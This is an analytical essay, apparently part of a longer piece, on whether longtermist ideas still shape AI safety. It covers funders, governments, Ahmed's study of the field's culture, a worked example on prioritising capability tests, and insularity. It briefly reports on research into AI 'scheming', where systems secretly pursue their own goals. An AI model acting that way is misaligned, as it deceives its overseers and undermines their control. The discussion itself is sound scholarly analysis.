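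Two years later, in *AI Program Update* (2025), the organisation renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Its AI grants went mainly towards reducing risks, and some people had wrongly concluded that it opposed AI development or technological progress in general. It again said it was not changing how it evaluated grants. It still thought most of the best opportunities were in preventing catastrophe, because the market doesn't reward companies for protecting everyone, competition discourages caution and governments had been slow to respond. These reasons explain why a charity would fund work that others won't, but not whose lives it is trying to protect.

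The 2025 announcement also expressed interest in helping humanity get the greatest benefits from AI, and a footnote suggested that one could describe this as reducing the risk of "missing the highest-upside outcomes". That is close to Bostrom's idea, which Cremer and Kemp found odd, that permanently failing to reach technological maturity would be an existential catastrophe. But the benefits named in the main text were scientific discoveries, better health and prosperity, all of which people alive today could enjoy.

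### Other philanthropic funders

Two of the funders openly invoke the long term. According to the bulletin, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn funds, exists to support the "long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life", and most of its grants go to reducing existential risk from AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, has the aim in its name. Together they gave about 7% of the philanthropic money in 2025 and are expected to give about 2% in 2026.

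The Survival and Flourishing Fund decides on most grants through its S-process. Part-time evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do, and software uses these estimates to simulate different ways of dividing the money. This is a formal version of cost-effectiveness reasoning, though evaluators can choose whose lives to count. Tallinn has also published his own priorities, which include off-switches, speed limits on AI development, certification of data centres and liability laws. Concern for the distant future could explain all of these priorities, but so could fear of being killed by AI soon.

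The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants ($5,000 to $200,000) to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. A researcher might accept a grant to study interpretability for six months without sharing the fund's hopes for the future. The fund has also become less important. It used to give around $6 million a year, but it has not reported on its grants since early 2024, and in 2026 it was looking for new leaders.

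Longview Philanthropy is harder to classify because it mostly advises wealthy donors, who give most of the money it moves. It also runs its own funds, one for work on frontier AI and another for digital minds. The interest in digital minds might reflect a desire for the posthuman future that critics describe, but it could also come from worry that computers will be able to suffer within a few years. If the 2026 estimate is right, Longview's clients provide much of a fifth of all philanthropic funding. Most of them have not publicly explained their reasons, which could include longtermism, concern for their children, or an adviser's persuasive case.

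Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, focuses on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. These interests don't fully fit either the present-lives case or the critics' frame.

Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, looks least like the funder critics have in mind. It supports academic research in several sciences, and its AI programme mainly aims to use AI for good and speed up AI development. In 2025 it spent about $10 million on 27 grants for the science of AI safety. The simpler explanation for this spending is that it wants the technology to work well, though a foundation that wants AI to advance faster could still fear extinction. It invites academic proposals on set topics and chooses among them, so its grantees have to make a scientific case whatever their private worries.

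### Governments, companies and investors

Governments can explain their spending on AI safety by present-day national security and economic advantage, without appealing to longtermism. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers said the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later, and the Commerce Department said the center would look at demonstrable risks, including weapons and cyber-attacks, and protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

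Government-funded researchers may have different reasons for their work than the governments do. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the British institute and now leads Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million. Researchers can move between government and philanthropic funding without changing their views on why the work matters.

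AI companies pay for safety research partly because it improves their products. Researchers who wanted AI systems to do what people intend helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, which also turned erratic text generators into usable chatbots. Companies also have to consider lawsuits, regulators and angry customers. Anthropic describes its purpose as developing advanced AI for the "long-term benefit of humanity", but that phrase could mean the next thirty years or the next million. Berger thinks charities should pay for independent checks, partly because, as he told Smith about AI companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

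The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder runs its programme on "AI resilience". The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. People could support work in all four areas without having heard of existential risk.

Venture investors have the plainest motive, which is profit. Those who put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company, in 2025 bought shares and hope to sell them for more. Individual investors may also care about safety, but a venture fund generally has to repay its clients within about a decade, so it can give little weight to the interests of people in the distant future.

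Much larger sums may come from people who own shares in the AI companies. Smith quotes an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would distribute around $40 billion, though only part would go to AI safety. The Next Web points out that a fall in AI share prices would also shrink the budget for safety. If this money arrives, many of the field's donors will have grown rich from the technology they are paying others to make safe, and they might give out of fear, guilt, loyalty to their colleagues or a wish to protect the value of their shares.

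## Can longtermist ideas shape the field if many members do not hold them?

Critics can reasonably reply to the surveys that longtermism could shape AI safety even if most researchers in the field reject it. The people who started the organisations, chose the problems and wrote the job advertisements may have been longtermists, and a researcher who takes one of those jobs works on the problems they chose, whatever she believes. If so, counting how many researchers hold longtermist views would miss most of longtermism's influence.

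Longtermist ideas could shape AI safety even if many of its members do not hold them, just as a religious order's beliefs can shape a hospital it founded, even if the surgeons are now all atheists. The hospital may still refuse to perform operations that the order forbids, though it sets broken legs the same way as every other hospital. The order's beliefs explain why the hospital exists, but they affect only some of what happens there. To show that longtermism still shapes AI safety, critics need to identify specific choices that the field would make differently without it.

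### Ahmed's study of the field's culture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton gave the most detailed version of this argument in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. The paper came out in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of First Monday. It describes how people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged into one "epistemic community", a group with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to know how this community sustains itself and how it turns moral claims into technical research and policy advice.

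Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues started in 2022 by using the FTX Future Fund's grants to find out who did AI safety work, as she explained in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink. Many of these people had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or physics, and had read the same few books by Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill. Ahmed takes her approach from the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who studied the builders of expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s and asked what they thought they were doing when they did AI.

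A longtermist fund's grants are a sensible place to look for longtermist influence, but looking there will overstate how widespread it is. The study also mostly leaves out AI ethics and other neighbouring communities, so it can't show whether AI safety is unusual in passing on its founders' assumptions.

Ahmed and colleagues identify four places where the community passes on its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

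Career advice passes on a ranking of the world's problems, mainly to students and people early in their careers. 80,000 Hours judged problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, and Ahmed told Overthink that it presented AI safety as doing well on all three. Its job board directed readers to openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and ends up building language models at a technology company. They say many people follow a similar path, but the story doesn't show how many do, or how many of them accept the ranking, since someone can use the job board just to find a well-paid job.

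Forecasts spread the expectation that AGI is coming, often with a date. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) calls forecasting a common feature of AI safety research, since the field tries to confront dangers before they arrive. The Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), a notice for one of Ahmed's talks, asks how AGI went from a niche thought experiment to something that politicians and journalists treat as inevitable. Part of her answer is that the community has its own polling organisations, which supply figures on how many people think AI will kill everyone. The idea has reached politicians. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), a podcast with Ahmed and others, Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer had gone round a room asking experts for their probability of doom.

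But a forecast has no moral content, and a senator can take one seriously without becoming a longtermist.

Computer scientists and engineers pick up a definition of the problem from research papers. Those who work on alignment usually accept that the task is to find out what people value, build those values into a system and test whether it keeps to them. Ahmed and colleagues found that much of this work appeared on web forums without peer review, and that people built on each other's posts very quickly. Ahmed told Hendrix that the Future Fund had paid for some computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and that they saw the money as "just a grant" and didn't look into the ideology behind it. This is her best example of influence without belief, but it would be stronger if the professors had changed their research to get the money. A donor who pays people to continue their existing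 work changes how much of it they do without changing its direction.

Prize competitions offer outsiders money to answer the organisers' questions. Contests in the field have included one with $20,000 in prizes for arguments about AI safety, one that asked students to explain existing research, and SafeBench, which offered $250,000. Entrants learn what the organisers consider a good answer, but they don't have to agree with it. A student could write a winning argument for AI safety and then return to studying an unrelated subject.

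Ahmed has since extended her account to the news media, telling UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that philanthropists fund journalism fellows in major newsrooms and that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. What this attention has achieved is less clear. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points out that a Senate roadmap for AI policy had a section on guarding against risks but made headlines for its focus on innovation.

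### Origin or lasting influence?

Ahmed and colleagues make a good case that longtermists helped to build these channels. Three kinds of evidence would help to answer the separate question of whether longtermism still shapes what comes through them.

The community grew after the Future Fund collapsed. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had asked her co-authors why their study would matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. The growth shows that the field didn't depend on one donor, but not that it could do without longtermist money, because other donors with similar ideas were still giving.

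Following researchers who moved to a funder with different aims would be more informative. *Transformer*'s *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* has some evidence about researchers who work for companies. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of *Transformer*, a publication about AI.) Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled that there was room for research with no commercial use, and suspected that such research had become harder to do. Another former employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

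Critics are therefore right that an institution can change what researchers do without changing what they believe. But here the pressure came from a company protecting its business, a motive that has little to do with concern for future generations.

The popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which studies models' internal workings, also shows how an agenda can spread. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why some of their colleagues had taken it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." If they are right, funders strongly influence what people study. That influence isn't specifically longtermist, though, since a longtermist could prefer a different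 topic and someone worried about faulty medical software could prefer this one. Transformer also reports that Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its interpretability work.

Ahmed's interviews suggest that many newcomers don't adopt longtermist views. She told Overthink that most of her interviewees were very earnest, but that not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism, and that later arrivals came for different reasons. Even in 2019, she knew people who wore effective altruism merchandise but said they didn't really identify with the movement and just liked the community.

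She also told Hendrix that people on the forums sometimes advised each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. If they are equally discreet about their own links when answering surveys, the surveys will undercount effective altruists, though anonymity should reduce the problem.

Newcomers can also accept a conclusion without learning the philosophy behind it. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that reading group members may skim the texts and leave believing that AI is an existential risk without understanding why. This supports Ahmed's picture of a community that reproduces its beliefs, but someone who hasn't followed the argument for AI risk probably hasn't worked out a position on the value of people in the distant future. The description of a later interview with Ahmed, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, emphasises urgency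 and American fear of China, and people can share both without becoming longtermists.

The training programme MATS could test whether newcomers adopt longtermist views. It has far more applicants than places, so it rejects many who are almost as good as those it accepts. It could ask all applicants about longtermism when they apply and again two years later, then compare those who just got in with those who just missed out. The two groups should start with similar views, so a gap two years later would suggest that the programme had changed people's minds. The comparison would be less clear if many rejected applicants joined similar programmes elsewhere.

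A project whose only purpose is to make the world better in a million years obviously can't be justified without longtermism. Most AI safety projects, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities, are harder to classify.

### Testing a model with and without future generations

Before a company releases a model, evaluators may check whether it could help someone carry out an attack. They choose tasks an attacker would need to complete, try hard to get the model to do them, and compare the results with what people can manage without it. If the model helps too much, the company can add safeguards or delay the release.

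None of these steps requires a theory of future generations. A government official may support the test in order to protect the public, a company lawyer to avoid being sued, and a parent to keep her children safe. A longtermist would also support it because a severe enough attack might end human history. All four could run the same test and agree about the result.

They may disagree about which test to run first, however. Suppose there is enough money for only one of two tests, each costing $2 million. One looks for help with malware that could shut down hospitals, the other for help with making a deadly pathogen. Suppose also that one in 100,000 pathogen attacks would lead to extinction, and that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. (All these numbers are invented.)

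| | Hospital malware | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test prevents an attack | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths in a typical attack | 20,000 | 1 million |
| Expected lives saved, counting people alive now | 200 | 108 |
| Expected lives saved, counting future people too | 200 | 1,108 |

The pathogen test saves 100 lives in expectation through typical attacks, and another 8 because of the small chance that all 8 billion people would die. Counting the trillion future people adds another 1,000 lives. An evaluator who counts only people alive now would test for malware first, while a longtermist would test for the pathogen first.

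Even ignoring benefits to future people, the pathogen test costs about $18,500 per life saved. That is more than mosquito nets cost per life saved, but far less than the American government will typically spend to save a life. So if a government took over from a longtermist funder, it would probably keep funding the test but might give it lower priority. Critics who want to find longtermism's influence should look at choices like this one, where two projects are both worth doing and only concern for the far future would put one ahead of the other.

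Ahmed argued in 2024 that instructions for making bioweapons had been online since the internet began, and that an attacker would still need a laboratory and materials. This objection to worrying about AI and bioweapons doesn't concern longtermism. If she is right, the chance that the bioweapons test prevents an attack might be one in a million. The test would then save about 1 present life in expectation, or 11 lives if future people count, and the malware test would be the better choice either way. Whether she is right depends on how much a model adds to what attackers can already find and do, which the evaluators are trying to measure.

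### Entrants with other reasons

The strongest evidence against lasting longtermist influence is the number of people who now reach AI safety by other routes. Transformer reports that most academics dismissed alignment until quite recently. Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion", but she now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years. Years of philosophical argument had left some people on the fringes of the community sceptical, but Ahmed observed that the release of ChatGPT suddenly made them very concerned.

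People in industry often have narrower interests. Torres told Hendrix that many employees of the leading companies either reject the TESCREAL ideologies or don't realise how close they are to them. Some of Torres's contacts at DeepMind work on specific technical problems and are critical of that worldview. Torres could reply that they still help to build AGI, but that reply is weaker for AI safety, because an engineer who stops a chatbot from explaining how to burn down a house has done something useful whether or not AGI is ever built.

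Governments give the word "safety" their own meanings. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls it a boundary object, a term that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on a precise definition. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety included protection from discrimination, while California's bill SB 1047 focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses. Wang accepts Ahmed's account of where much of the concern about extinction came from. But if officials can adopt the word and change its meaning, longtermists have lost some control over what they started.

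Many research questions also make sense without any moral theory. On Overthink, Ahmed gave the example of watermarking, which hides a signal in a model's output so that people can tell a machine wrote it. She called it a limited technical fix that made a lot of sense and wondered why the people working on it needed a story about saving the future.

Strict standards of proof in alignment research can also be justified without longtermism. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits Bostrom with first describing alignment as an effort to prevent harm, separate from the effort to make AI more capable. But Navaie defends strict standards by comparison with aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where engineers must show that particular failures will not happen. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie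 doesn't propose that number for AI, since nobody has the accident statistics to support it. Navaie's principle is that a claim of safety needs stronger evidence when a failure would be worse or harder to reverse. Longtermists will think extinction calls for the strongest evidence, but so will most other people, because they would be killed too.

Some grantmakers sound more like the second group. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Open Philanthropy staff member lukeprog wrote that he had personally believed since 2010 that if anyone built superintelligence under conditions like today's, "probably everyone dies (or is severely disempowered)". He added that the organisation had no single view.

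### The debate over insularity

Newcomers may still have little say in what the field does. According to Transformer, effective altruists dominate AI safety, unlike global health or animal welfare, partly because they got there so early. Its example is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR began as a project of another safety organisation and has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours. Researchers and funders in the San Francisco area often share offices, friends and homes. Even people who work on alignment professionally can't join the AI Alignment Forum until existing members trust them.

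People in the field defend some of this as efficient. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been hiring, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Speed is a good reason to skip a journal but a worse reason to avoid outsiders altogether, since they are the most likely to question assumptions that everyone else shares.

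*Transformer* also quotes a paper on research into AI "scheming", in which systems secretly pursue their own goals. The paper warns that a small, tight-knit group writes most of the work claiming to find such behaviour, and that people worried about rogue AI may be too quick to see it. It also says that most safety researchers are motivated by "genuine concern about the impact of powerful AI on society". That is a generous description from critics, but it doesn't specify whether the concern is for society now or far in the future.

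The group isn't uniform, however. *aog's shortform*, posted on a forum for safety researchers, describes several "scenes" within AI risk. One, around MIRI and the campaigners for a pause, thinks catastrophe is likely and wants to stop AI development. Another, around Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic, works on practical safety techniques for existing kinds of models. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* noticed the same division in experts' complaints about their own field. Some thought it too insular and extreme, while others thought it too close to the leading AI companies. People would not have such different plans if an institution had passed on one set of beliefs to all of them.

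Navaie has begun to measure one possible harm of insularity, the lack of outside checks. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. With such a small sample, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie did all the coding alone. The pilot also had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, so it doesn't show that alignment research gets fewer outside checks than other machine-learning research.

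Critics of AI safety have an insular literature too. The editors of the special issue that published Ahmed's paper told Hendrix that the contributors had peer-reviewed each other's work. The editors chose this arrangement because reviewers elsewhere had called some of the papers too negative or too quick to generalise about people, which the editors saw as pressure not to criticise the powerful. They may have been right about that pressure, but a reviewer from AI safety might have asked Ahmed and colleagues for an example, still missing, of a project that researchers chose because of longtermism and would have dropped without it.
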